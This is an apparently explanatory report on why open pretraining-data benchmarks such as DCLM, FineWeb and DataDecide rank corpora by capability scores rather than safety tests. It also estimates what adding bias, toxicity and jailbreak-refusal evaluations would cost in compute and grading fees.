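# Why pretraining data experiments are scored on capability alone: costs, incentives and proposed remedies

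## How small experiments are used to choose pretraining data

A pretraining corpus is the large body of text on which developers first train a language model. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that really came next. After billions or trillions of tokens, the result is a base model, which can continue almost any text and has picked up a good deal of grammar, fact and reasoning. Developers then use post-training to teach the base model to follow instructions, hold conversations and decline harmful requests.

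AI companies and open research groups choose between versions of a pretraining corpus by running data ablations, in which they train otherwise identical models on different versions and compare them. They rank the versions by capability scores, which are results on tests of knowledge, reasoning, language or code. They almost never consider safety outcomes, meaning measured properties of a model's behaviour such as toxic output, social bias or compliance with harmful requests. People who work on training data give several reasons for this, including cost, the lack of an agreed target, competition, and the view that safety should be handled in post-training. How good those reasons are depends partly on how the experiments work.

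### The choices in a corpus

Many corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Much of it is menus, spam, machine-made filler and copies of other pages, so developers filter it. C4, an early and widely used corpus, was made by filtering the April 2019 crawl with simple hand-written rules. For later corpora, developers often use a classifier, a small program that scores each page for quality, and keep only about the top 10 percent. They must also decide how strictly to remove near-duplicates, and in what proportions to mix web pages with code, mathematics, encyclopaedia articles and forum posts.

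Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) write in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that practitioners have little theory or intuition to guide their choice of pretraining data, so they train models and see what happens. The direct test would be to train a full-size model on every candidate corpus. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric AI in the Age of Large Language Models*, call that prohibitively costly and cite a figure of over $100 million for building GPT-4 once.

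Developers train small models, called proxy models, to predict which corpus would be best for training a much larger model. Wang and colleagues describe how AI companies divide this work. A data team trains one small model on each candidate corpus, using identical settings, and recommends the corpus that produces the best model. A separate team then trains the large model on that corpus and tunes the settings to suit it. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) calls small proxy models the standard approach to choosing pretraining data.

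### One entry to DataComp-LM

Companies seldom publish these experiments, but DataComp-LM (DCLM), a public competition dating from 2024, uses the same method. Participants compete by proposing training sets, while the training code and computing budget stay constant. Xu and colleagues observe that data benchmarks of this kind reverse the ordinary machine-learning benchmark, in which everyone gets the same data and tries to build a better model. The project's code repository, mlfoundations' *DataComp-LM (DCLM)*, describes what an entry involves.

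A participant first picks one of five scales. Compute is measured in H100 hours, each being one hour of use of one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Scale | Parameters | Training tokens | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400M-1x | 412 million | 8.2 billion | 26 |
| 1B-1x | 1.4 billion | 28 billion | 240 |
| 3B-1x | 2.8 billion | 55.9 billion | 740 |
| 7B-1x | 6.9 billion | 138 billion | 3,700 |
| 7B-2x | 6.9 billion | 276 billion | 7,300 |

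"1x" means compute-optimal training, the balance of model size and training text that produces the best model for a given amount of computing. That is about 20 tokens per parameter, and "2x" doubles that ratio. The smallest entry takes one chip a little over a day. The largest would take eight chips 38 days, which is enough computing to run the smallest 280 times.

In the filtering track, participants start from a pool that the organisers supply, which contains text extracted from Common Crawl pages with no further processing. At the four larger scales, the pool holds nearly sixty times as many tokens as the model trains on, so participants can discard about 98 percent of it and still have enough for the training run without repeating a page. In the mixing track, participants bring their own sources, such as Wikipedia or GitHub. Those who only want to test a new quality filter at the last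 step can use a partly processed pool, which has a separate leaderboard.

Participants may write their own code for all of this, but after that they must use the organisers' scripts. One script cuts the text into tokens and shuffles it. Another trains the model, using an architecture and hyperparameters that the organisers have fixed for each scale. Hyperparameters are settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's parameters. A third script runs the trained model through 53 tests and writes the scores to a results file. To enter the leaderboard, the participant opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add this file to the public repository. Each step also saves a small record identifying its inputs, so readers can trace a score to the model and corpus that produced it.

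Errors in shared evaluation code can distort reported scores. In September 2025, mlfoundations announced that the formula for its average scores had used wrong baseline values. Correcting them lowered the main average of its own best 7B model from 57.1 to 56.0. The group expects the ranking of entries to stay the same but warns against comparing old scores with new ones.

Changing the pretraining data can raise a model's benchmark scores substantially. The DCLM team trained one 7B model on 280 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, and another on the same amount of their own corpus, DCLM-Baseline. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects, the first scored 37.3 and the second 50.8. A gain this large, without a bigger model or longer training, gives developers a strong reason to keep running such comparisons.

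### Why developers trust small runs

This method assumes that the corpus that performs best with a small model would also perform best with a large one. mlfoundations report that DCLM has yielded datasets that "perform well across scales". This is encouraging, but a team that trains a large model only on the best corpus from the small experiments can't learn whether another corpus would have done better. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection to earlier work in general, and adds the missing runs by training larger models on the other corpora too.

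DataDecide trained models on 25 corpora, some of them well-known releases and others variants with a different filter, mixture or degree of deduplication. For each corpus, it trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds per size, for a total of 1,050 models. The seed determines the initial parameter values and the order of the training data. A full training run used 100 tokens per parameter, five times the compute-optimal amount, because developers now commonly overtrain small models to make them cheaper to use. The 1-billion-parameter models stood in for the expensive model a developer wants to build, and the team completed all three runs at that size. At smaller sizes, it stopped the second and third runs early to save compute.

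Since they had trained a 1B model on every corpus, they knew the right answer for every pair and could count how often a small experiment found it. They call the result decision accuracy:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{(A,B)\in\mathcal{P}}\mathbb{I}\big(\operatorname{sign}(\hat{y}_A-\hat{y}_B)=\operatorname{sign}(y_A-y_B)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of all pairs of corpora, $y_A$ is the average score over three seeds of the 1B models trained on corpus A, and $\hat{y}_A$ is the score that the small experiment predicts. The function $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. A pair therefore counts as correct when the small experiment and the 1B models agree on which corpus is better, regardless of the size of the gap. Guessing would give about 50 percent.

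Ranking the corpora by the scores of 150M models gave a decision accuracy of about 80 percent, which means that roughly 240 of the 300 possible pairs among the 25 corpora were ordered correctly. A 150M run takes about 2 percent of the compute of a 1B run under these rules. Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight versions of a method that trains models of several sizes on each corpus, fits a curve (a scaling law) and extends it to the target size. None of them gave better decisions than the plain ranking for the same compute.

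The tests behind this average differ widely. ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, ranked the corpora reliably with a tiny fraction of the target compute. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, was almost useless until the experiment was itself a partly trained 1B model. Two quantities explain much of this difference. One is seed variance, the spread in scores between runs that differ only in their seed, which at 1B reached a standard deviation of 2 percentage points for some corpora on most tasks. The other is how far apart the corpora score on the test. A test can rank two corpora only if the gap between their scores exceeds the noise, and the same would be true of a test for toxic output.

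Small experiments can be more informative when they record the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, instead of only whether its answer was right or wrong. When a small model gets nearly every question wrong, its accuracy reveals little, but changes in these probabilities can still show small improvements. With this scoring, two coding tests that had been useless for small models reached a decision accuracy of about 80 percent, while two mathematics tests did not improve.

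Researchers who rank corpora at a single model size cannot predict crossovers, where one corpus gives better results in small models but another does in larger ones. Magnusson and colleagues often saw scaling curves cross, though they found it hard to tell real crossovers from noise. They also tested only models of up to 1 billion parameters, at a single ratio of tokens to parameters.

Wang and colleagues raise a more awkward problem, which lies in the identical settings that are supposed to make the comparison fair. They trained a 125M model on DCLM's corpus and on a more strictly deduplicated version of it. At one common learning rate the original won. At a slightly higher one the stricter version won. Their explanation starts from a single training step, which changes the loss on held-out text (a measure of how badly the model predicts it) by approximately

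$$-\eta\,\nabla\ell_{\text{val}}\cdot\nabla\ell+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\nabla\ell^{T}H\,\nabla\ell$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\nabla\ell$ the direction in which the loss on the corpus rises fastest, $\nabla\ell_{\text{val}}$ the same for the held-out text, and $H$ the curvature of the held-out loss. The first term reflects how closely learning from the corpus lines up with learning the held-out text. The second grows with the square of the learning rate, so at ordinary rates it can outweigh the first and swap two corpora in the ranking.

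Their remedy is to train proxy models at a much lower learning rate than usual, where the first term dominates. Across 23 corpora and variants, the ranking from a 125M model then had a rank correlation above 0.95 (1 means identical order) with the ranking from 1B models tuned separately for each corpus. This is the strongest result in favour of small runs, but it concerns held-out loss, and *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* cautions that loss on generic text is a poor guide to benchmark scores.

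Other recent results are mixed on whether small-scale rankings hold at larger scales. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) tested how well models trained on text of one quality level predicted text of another, and found that the pattern depended only mildly on scale between 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) examined how many times to repeat a small corpus. On Wikipedia-derived text, 36 repetitions beat 24 for a 35M model, but the order reversed at 80M. This shows that a ranking can flip over a modest change in size, but it is only weak evidence against a 150M comparison of whole corpora, because the models are tiny and the choice was between repetition counts rather than corpora.

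On balance, small experiments are a sound way to choose data for capability. A small run takes little compute and usually identifies which corpus will give higher capability scores, though there is a real chance of error when two corpora are close. Magnusson and colleagues did not test whether small models predict safety outcomes equally well, since they computed decision accuracy only for question-answering, code and mathematics. They released all their models, so anyone can add a new test without training anything.

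### Corpus, base model and finished model

Discussions of "safe data" tend to conflate three things: what a corpus contains, what a base model does, and what the model does after post-training. One of the variants in DataDecide shows how these differ. It is Dolma 1.7, an open corpus of 2.3 trillion tokens, with the Reddit text removed.

That changed what the corpus contains. One could count the insults or pieces of medical advice in both versions before training any model, but those counts would not show how a model trained on either version would behave.

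Researchers have to train and test a base model to learn how it behaves. A base model continues text and has not been trained to refuse requests. If asked how to pick a lock, it may write the instructions, a list of similar questions, or the rest of a forum thread, because each is a plausible continuation. Researchers can still measure how often it produces abuse or which stereotypes it produces most often, and compare the version trained with Reddit data to the version trained without it.

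Post-training then deliberately changes the behaviour again. The finished model may refuse the lock-picking request whichever corpus it was trained on, or the two versions may still have differences that post-training did not remove. Finding out requires testing the finished models. The two stages are also not fully separate. Dolma 1.7 includes Flan, a collection of tasks written as instructions, so a base model can be trained on instruction-following examples before post-training begins. DataDecide also includes a variant of Dolma 1.7 without Flan.

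DCLM and DataDecide both measure base models. A DCLM entry is complete once the base model has been evaluated, and no post-training is required. In DataDecide's ethics statement, Magnusson and colleagues acknowledge that choices about pretraining data "heavily impact downstream model behavior", and they encourage others to study the biases that data selection may introduce.

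## What open data benchmarks score and what they leave out

The best-known public comparisons of pretraining corpora rank them by capability scores and give safety tests almost no weight. Some of the teams behind these comparisons did look at safety, but they usually tested one finished model after choosing its corpus, or studied the text itself. The one clear exception is *MixtureVitae* (Nguyen, May and colleagues, 2025), which reports how often harmful prompts succeeded against models trained on four different corpora with the same recipe, but still ranks the corpora by ten capability tests.

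### How DCLM's scores are made up

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced DCLM, uses three scores to judge each corpus. The first is accuracy on MMLU, with five solved examples placed before each question. The second, CORE, is an average over 22 tasks that give a fairly steady signal even in small models. The third, EXTENDED, is an average over all 53 tasks in the suite, including MMLU and the CORE tasks.

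A model that guesses gets half the answers right on a yes-or-no test but only a quarter on a test with four options. The team therefore rescales each accuracy before averaging:

$$c_i=\frac{a_i-r_i}{1-r_i},\qquad \text{EXTENDED}=\frac{1}{53}\sum_{i=1}^{53}c_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the model's accuracy on task $i$ and $r_i$ is the accuracy that guessing would give. The centred score $c_i$ is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect result, and the published tables show it multiplied by 100.

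CORE has no safety task. It covers skills such as school science, common sense, reading comprehension, quiz questions, pronoun resolution and simple algorithms. EXTENDED adds mathematics, law exams and biomedical questions, along with four tasks that have some bearing on safety. BBQ has about 55,000 multiple-choice questions designed to reveal social biases along nine dimensions. Two Winogender sets, with 60 examples each, use sentences that differ only in the gender of a pronoun. In the fourth task, the model must detect personal data, such as usernames and email addresses, in text.

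Detecting personal data is a skill, and a model that has it could still leak such data. BBQ and Winogender come closer to measuring behaviour, but EXTENDED scores them on accuracy, as it does every other task, so a model can lose points for poor reading as well as for bias. The Winogender sets are also very small, and on a two-choice test with 60 questions, three more correct answers raise the centred score by 10 points.

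EXTENDED weights its 53 tasks equally. If a new corpus raised the BBQ score by 10 centred points and changed nothing else, EXTENDED would rise by 10/53, or about 0.19 points. A 10-point rise on each of the four safety-related tasks would add about 0.75 points.

The gaps between corpora are often much larger. Li and colleagues trained 7B models on four older corpora, and the EXTENDED scores ranged from 18.0 for C4 to 19.8 for RefinedWeb, a heavily filtered web corpus. The 7B models trained on FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline differed by 7.3 points. A large change in measured bias could therefore affect the ranking only when two corpora were nearly tied, as C4 and RedPajama were at 18.0 and 18.2.

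When the team building DCLM-Baseline was deciding what share of web pages its quality classifier should keep, two options nearly tied on EXTENDED. Keeping the top 15 percent scored 21.5, and keeping the top 10 percent scored 21.4. A 10-point difference on BBQ would have been enough to reverse that order, but it probably would not have changed the decision. The team chose the top 10 percent, which scored 1.2 points higher on CORE and 2 points higher on MMLU.

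They used the same scores to decide what the classifier should treat as good text. The classifier scored 41.0 on CORE when trained to favour pages resembling instruction-and-answer data and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and 35.7 when trained to favour pages resembling Wikipedia. Since the classifier discards nine-tenths of the pages, this choice could plausibly affect how a model writes about people as well as what it knows, but the published scores would barely reflect such an effect.

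In an appendix on earlier work, Li and colleagues separate filters that improve performance from filters with other purposes, such as removing toxic speech, private information or copyrighted text. They describe the second kind as "less relevant to this work" but add that it matters in real data pipelines. In their conclusion, they list safety, fairness and multilinguality as important directions for expanding DCLM.

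That gap matters beyond DCLM's own leaderboard because later projects have built on its benchmark or its curation methods. Li and colleagues list WebOrganizer, Nemotron-CC and Olmo 2 among them.

### DCLM's bias and toxicity tests

The DCLM team also ran five tests on its final model and three outside models of similar size, and published the results in an appendix.

CivilComments tests whether the model can recognise toxic comments. The copyright test measures how much protected text the model reproduces. RealToxicityPrompts gives the model the beginning of a text and measures how often its continuation is toxic. BBQ and Winogender are the bias tests that also appear in EXTENDED. Higher scores are better on CivilComments, BBQ and Winogender, and lower scores are better on the other two.

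| Test | DCLM-Baseline | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral v0.3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| BBQ | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Winogender | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Copyright | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

On most of these tests, the DCLM model looks similar to the others. It produced toxic text slightly less often, and its bias scores fall within or near their range. The exception is CivilComments, where it came last, 21 points behind Llama 3.

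General ability does not explain that result well, and someone who saw only the capability scores would not have expected it. The DCLM model scored 63.7 on MMLU, about the same as Mistral at 62.7, but it was 14 points worse than Mistral at recognising toxic comments on CivilComments. It beat Llama 2 by almost 18 points on MMLU and still did slightly worse on CivilComments.

The DCLM filter may be responsible. A classifier that favours clear explanations could remove many of the arguments and insults from which a model learns what toxic comments look like. But the table isn't enough to tell, because the four models differ in much more than their filters. Llama 3, for example, was trained on 15 trillion tokens and the DCLM model on 2.6 trillion. The developers of the other three models also have not published their training data.

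The team overreaches in concluding that DCLM-Baseline has roughly as much bias and toxicity as the other models' training datasets. Similar behaviour in the models is weak evidence of similar text in the datasets, and the results have no error margins.

The team had already trained models with matching settings on C4, RedPajama, RefinedWeb and FineWeb-Edu, but the appendix gives no results for those models on the five tests. Running the tests on them too could have shown how much the choice of corpus mattered. The appendix shows that the finished model was not unusually toxic, but that result could not have helped anyone choose the data.

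### FineWeb and DataDecide

The company Hugging Face built FineWeb, a web corpus of 15 trillion tokens, and selected its educational pages to make FineWeb-Edu. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) tested the steps in building the corpus by training two models of 1.7 billion parameters on each version, with different seeds and different samples of the text. They averaged the two models' scores on eight benchmarks chosen for giving reliable readings in small models: CommonsenseQA, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, PIQA, SIQA, WinoGrande, ARC and MMLU.

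All eight benchmarks test knowledge or reasoning, including SIQA (Social Interaction QA), which covers common sense in everyday social situations, not prejudice.

The team used these scores to decide which pages stayed in FineWeb. They tested 16 candidate filters, including one that drops pages where few lines end in punctuation, and kept the three that raised the average most. Together the three filters removed about 22 percent of the tokens and raised the average by about 1 percent. An earlier set of basic filters included a blocklist of adult websites, and the team judged that set by its effect on the same benchmarks. So the published test of even a filter with an obvious safety purpose measured capability. The team also anonymised email addresses and public IP addresses before release.

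Penedo and colleagues examined bias by studying which words occur together. FineWeb overrepresents words such as "man" and "christian", and its most skewed associations link religion with dating, as in "christian dating" and "jewish singles". The associations in FineWeb-Edu are more typical of history and health writing, such as "man" with "king" and "woman" with "pregnancy". The team found no strong bias across gender, religion and age. These associations describe the text, so they don't show whether a model trained on FineWeb-Edu would stereotype women less, or just differently.

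A second analysis measured the perplexity of trained models on many kinds of writing. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts a text better. The FineWeb model generally had lower perplexity than the FineWeb-Edu model on 4chan, on Gab (a social network) and on the "manosphere", a group of forums about men and masculinity. It also did better on Reddit and on tweets in African American English. The FineWeb-Edu model did better on Wikipedia and academic papers.

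The team ran this analysis to see how well each corpus covered different kinds of text, and did not present it as a safety test. The 4chan result does not establish that FineWeb-Edu is safer, because low perplexity on abusive posts means only that a model predicts such posts well once they are in its input. The model may seldom write abuse when given an ordinary prompt, and familiarity with abuse may even help it recognise some. For African American English, a worse fit would count against FineWeb-Edu on fairness.

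Penedo and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that they evaluated only on academic benchmarks, without instruction tuning or alignment. They suggest that tests closer to how people use language models might be more reliable.

DataDecide ranks its 25 corpora by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tasks. These are the FineWeb benchmarks, with the easy and hard parts of ARC counted separately and BoolQ added. Magnusson and colleagues chose these tasks because they suit models of up to 1 billion parameters. None of the ten tests safety, so the published ranking can show whether removing Reddit from Dolma harms a model's knowledge of school science, but not whether it makes the model less abusive.

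Because these lists overlap, results from different teams are easier to compare. The overlap also means that several separate projects have judged corpus quality by much the same criteria.

### Corpora and benchmarks since 2025

MixtureVitae is the most important counterexample because it measures a safety outcome across corpora while holding the training recipe fixed. Its 211-billion-token corpus is designed mainly to reduce copyright risk and combines public-domain and openly licensed text with a large amount of synthetic instruction and reasoning data.

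Nguyen and colleagues red-teamed models trained on four corpora, meaning they deliberately tried to draw harmful output from them. An appendix gives the share of attacks that succeeded on three safety tests. Because the models shared a training recipe, differences between them are much easier to attribute to the data than differences between DCLM-Baseline and Llama 3. The experiment also shows that a team can include safety in an ordinary comparison of corpora.

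The attack success rate is a limited guide to safer data. An attack can fail because a base model avoids harmful content, or because it doesn't understand the request and produces unrelated text. MixtureVitae contains many examples of instructions and answers, whereas a plain web corpus has few, so models trained on them may differ in how well they follow any request. A low success rate is reassuring only if the model can also answer harmless requests of similar difficulty.

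MixtureVitae reports safety results but bases its main ranking on an average over ten tasks, most of them also used in DataDecide. To show what each part of the corpus contributes, it also compares variants with parts removed, using the same ten tasks and tests of mathematics, code and instruction-following. Removing the instruction and mathematics data cut accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 47 to 3 percent. Those data are also the part of the corpus most likely to affect how a model responds to a harmful request, so red-teaming the same variants would have been especially informative.

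*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) makes a safety outcome its main result. The researchers varied the last 500 million tokens of pretraining, using either ordinary web text or a corpus about safety. They then gave the models the same post-training and measured how much their refusals of harmful requests declined during the final stage, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. They repeated the comparison with three seeds.

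The researchers checked for two problems that any similar experiment would face. The first was overlap between test questions and training data, which makes a test misleading. Of 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails, one of the safety tests, 196 overlapped with the safety corpus, including 185 exact matches. The researchers removed the overlapping prompts before reporting results. The second problem was repetition. The safety corpus had only 219 million tokens, so the model saw the text more than twice. Most of the effect remained when they trained on it just once, which suggests that repetition was not the main cause. The experiment compares versions of the data by a safety outcome, but it studies one late stage of pretraining and is not a benchmark for ranking corpora.

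The table sets these two studies beside the earlier projects.

| Project | Main score or result | Safety outcome | Where the team measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM, by Li and colleagues | MMLU, CORE (22 tasks) and EXTENDED (53 tasks) | Bias tasks within EXTENDED; five bias, toxicity and copyright tests in an appendix | EXTENDED for each corpus; the appendix tests only on the final model and three outside models |
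| FineWeb, by Penedo and colleagues | Average of eight capability benchmarks | No direct test; perplexity on forums such as 4chan, and a bias analysis of the text | Perplexity on FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu models; bias in the two corpora |
| DataDecide, by Magnusson and colleagues | Average of ten capability tasks | None among the ten tasks | Not applicable |
| MixtureVitae, by Nguyen and colleagues | Average of ten capability tasks | Attack success on three safety tests | Models trained on four corpora with one recipe |
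| *Similar Models Learn Differently* | Loss of refusals during post-training | Same as the main result | Each version of the late pretraining data |

These are a few published projects, and companies' private experiments could look different. Other recent work nevertheless shows the same emphasis on performance. Fan, Xian and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning*, describe a method developed at ByteDance for choosing a tenth of FineWeb. They state the general problem as

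$$\mathbb{U}^*=\underset{\mathbb{U}\subset\mathbb{D},\;|\mathbb{U}|=S}{\arg\max}\;\mathcal{A}\Big(\arg\min_{w}\mathcal{L}(w,T,\mathbb{U})\Big)$$

The goal is to find the subset $\mathbb{U}$ of size $S$, drawn from a full corpus $\mathbb{D}$, that produces the best model. The inner part of the formula represents training a model with parameters $w$ on $\mathbb{U}$ for $T$ tokens, and $\mathcal{A}$ is whatever evaluation the developer cares about, which could include a safety test.

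Fan and colleagues select text by its quality and diversity because training a model on every possible subset is infeasible. They compare the resulting corpus with others by average performance on 12 tasks. It scored 2.6 percent higher than the original FineWeb and only 0.7 percent higher than the best rival selection. With differences that small, a developer could reasonably use a safety result to choose between two corpora.

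The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar practice in model development. For midtraining, a late stage of pretraining that uses more specialised data, the developers test each new source in a small run. Half the text comes from the previous large run's mixture and half from the new source. Their stated aim is to learn how the source affects training dynamics and downstream performance. They also look for "bad data" by inspecting batches that make the training loss jump suddenly. This method finds text that destabilises training, but it can miss harmful text that is easy to learn from, such as fluent instructions for making a weapon.

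*DataPrep-Bench* (Liang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models prepare data for fine-tuning, a later stage of training. It covers mathematics, science, medicine, law, finance and general text, with no separate domain for safety. It defines data quality as usefulness for training and scores each dataset by the performance of a model trained on it. In the experiments, adding synthetic domain data often made models worse. According to the paper, checks on the surface quality of the text would have missed this. The same argument would favour testing trained models for safety instead of relying on filters and word counts.

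## The view that safety evaluation costs too much

Testing a proxy model for safety costs very little compared with training it, even when another language model grades the answers. Cost becomes a serious obstacle when a team wants to be confident about a small difference between two corpora, because it must train many models on each. Tests that require post-training or long tasks can also be expensive.

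### What teams already spend

Comparing corpora takes a lot of compute even without safety tests. Li and colleagues ran 416 baseline experiments for DCLM and used about 1.2 million H100 hours in all, of which they recorded about 859,000 as training. The 7B models took 713,000 of those training hours, or 83 percent, while the smallest models took 1,700. For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues trained over 70 models in an estimated 80,000 H100 hours.

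These hours can be priced using *PlaylistEval* (2026), a study of AI judges for long videos, which assumed $4 an hour for an H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. At the same price for an H100, which may be a little high, DCLM's recorded training would cost $3.4 million today and FineWeb's experiments $320,000.

A team that has spent this much has several reasons to resist another set of tests. It would have to run them on hundreds of models, and perhaps at many points during each training run. Many safety tests ask for written answers, which take more work to grade than multiple-choice answers. Someone also has to write and maintain the test code. If the computing budget is fixed, every hour used for safety tests is an hour taken from other work, and 240 hours would be enough to try one more filter at DCLM's 1B scale.

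Teams shorten capability tests too. Penedo and colleagues cut large benchmarks to 1,000 questions to evaluate their models efficiently during training. A team that already trims its knowledge tests would understandably hesitate to add a bias test with 55,000 questions.

### Multiple-choice tests

To answer a multiple-choice question, a base model assigns a probability to each option, and the evaluation code takes the most probable one. The model only has to read text. Reading one token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter. Training on one token takes about six, because the computer must also work out how to change each parameter, which costs about twice as much as reading. For a model with $N$ parameters, a test of $T$ tokens therefore costs about $2NT$ operations, and training on $D$ tokens costs about $6ND$. The cost of the test as a share of the cost of training is

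$$\frac{2NT}{6ND}=\frac{T}{3D}$$

The number of parameters cancels out, so the share depends only on the length of the test and the amount of training text.

BBQ, the bias test in DCLM's suite, has 55,006 questions with three options each. If the evaluation code runs each option separately, with the question and a few solved examples, and each run takes 400 tokens, the whole test takes 55,006 × 3 × 400, or about 66 million tokens. Evaluating a model on a token takes about a third of the compute needed to train on it. BBQ would therefore add about 0.08 percent to the compute for DCLM's 1B run, which trains on 28.8 billion tokens, and 0.27 percent for the 400M run, which trains on 8.2 billion.

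BBQ would add about 11 minutes to the 240-hour 1B run and about 4 minutes to the 26-hour 400M run, if the chips work as efficiently during the test as they do in training. Evaluation code is often less efficient, but even if the test took ten times as long, it would add less than 1 percent to the 1B run and less than 3 percent to the 400M run.

For a 7B model, the same calculation gives about 35 minutes. If all 416 DCLM experiments had used 7B models, running BBQ on every one would have taken about 240 H100 hours, as much as one 1B training run.

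Testing throughout training would take more compute. Running all of BBQ 30 times would add about 2 percent to the 1B run and 8 percent to the 400M run. That would be a good reason to use fewer questions, as Penedo and colleagues did when testing capability, or to test only the final model.

DCLM's participants already run BBQ as part of the standard evaluation script, so cost can't explain why the result counts for so little in the rankings.

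### Written answers

Testing a model for toxic output or compliance with harmful requests usually requires it to generate text, which uses chips less efficiently than processing existing text. A chip can process all the tokens in an existing passage at once, but the model must generate new tokens one at a time, and the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again for each one. Much of the chip's capacity for arithmetic sits idle during these fetches. Evaluators recover some of that capacity by having the model answer many prompts at the same time, so that each fetch serves all of them.

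Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) report the measured cost of a large test of this kind in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started with the 1B models released by Magnusson and colleagues, three for each of 25 corpora. They gave every model the same safety post-training twice, with different seeds, producing 150 models. Each model then answered each of 6,226 prompts 20 times. About half of the prompts were harmful requests wrapped in a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get past a model's refusals. Another language model judged whether each answer was a refusal.

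Generating and grading these 124,520 answers took an average of 1.87 H200 hours per model, or about $7.50 at $4 an hour. Pretraining one of the 1B models again took the team about 745 H200 hours, so the test cost about 0.25 percent as much as the pretraining.

Testing smaller models did not save any time. Generation and grading averaged 2.1 hours for models with 150 million and 300 million parameters. The grading model stays the same size whatever model is tested, so testing takes a larger share of the total compute as the training run gets smaller. Two hours would be about 8 percent of DCLM's smallest run, assuming the two kinds of chip are equivalent. But few data ablations would need 124,520 answers per model. At the same rate, 3,000 answers would take about three minutes, plus the time to load the models.

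Many teams would pay a company to run the LLM judge, the language model that grades the answers. If Li and colleagues had collected 3,000 written answers from a model in each of their 416 experiments, they would have had about 1.25 million answers to grade. In *VLURes*, a test of how well models understand images and text, Atuhurra, Ali and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost of 1.28 million gradings by Gemini 1.5 Pro at $1,191. That is about 0.03 percent of the $3.4 million for DCLM's training.

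Newer judges can be much cheaper. Atuhurra and colleagues based their estimate on 927 million input tokens and 6.4 million output tokens. The table applies more recent prices to the same amounts. The Qwen3 prices come from *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026), and the Claude Sonnet 4.6 price comes from *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026).

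| Judge | Price per million tokens (input / output) | 1.28 million gradings | 3,000 gradings (one model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2025 estimate | $1.25 / $5.00 | $1,191 | $2.79 |
| Qwen3-32B, September 2026 | $0.15 / $0.60 | $143 | $0.34 |
| Qwen3-235B, September 2026 | $0.22 / $0.88 | $210 | $0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, April 2026 | $3.00 / $15.00 | $2,878 | $6.75 |

These figures assume short gradings, with about 725 input tokens and a score of about five output tokens. Long instructions raise the price. In the study that supplied the Qwen3 prices, judges read about 7,500 tokens per grading, and the 211,386 gradings cost about $288. At that rate, 1.25 million gradings would cost about $1,700.

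Prices can also be much higher. *FaithfulBench* (2026), which tests how models advise religious users, spent about $1,415 on 99,900 gradings by Gemini 3.6 Flash, or 1.4 cents each. At that price, grading 3,000 answers from each of 416 models would cost about $17,700. That is still only 0.5 percent of DCLM's training cost, but the percentage is much higher for small runs. Grading would cost about $42 per model, while DCLM's smallest training run costs about $104. A university group working only at that scale could reasonably object to a 40 percent increase.

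Such a group would have a strong reason to pick a cheaper judge. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the same grading work cost $62.30 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and $4.27 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Autorubric* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Flash cost about a sixth as much as Claude Sonnet 4.5. The cheaper judge gave higher scores but ranked the systems in the same order. This is encouraging because a data ablation mainly needs the order. However, the study compared only three systems and did not establish which judge was more accurate.

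The cost of grading written answers is therefore a poor reason to omit safety tests from large comparisons. It matters more for very small models, where the choice of judge can change the cost by a factor of ten or more.

### Post-training and agent tests

A team has to post-train a model before it can test whether the finished model will refuse harmful requests. Chang and colleagues used an average of 29.9 H200 hours to post-train each 1B model, which was 4 percent of the compute they used to pretrain it on 100 billion tokens. DCLM's 1B run uses less than a third as much text, so the same post-training would add about 12 percent to its compute.

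The objection is reasonable at the smallest scale, where post-training every model could add more than 70 percent to the compute used. Chang and colleagues spent about 21 H200 hours on each 300M model, including roughly two for generation and grading. DCLM's smallest run, with a somewhat larger model, takes 26 H100 hours.

Technical skill also affects the cost. Chang and colleagues at first needed 66 H200 hours to post-train a 1B model. They then found that the chips were spending most of their time exchanging data, and they more than halved the cost by changing how the chips divided the work. A team without that expertise might have paid twice as much and concluded that testing post-trained models was impractical.

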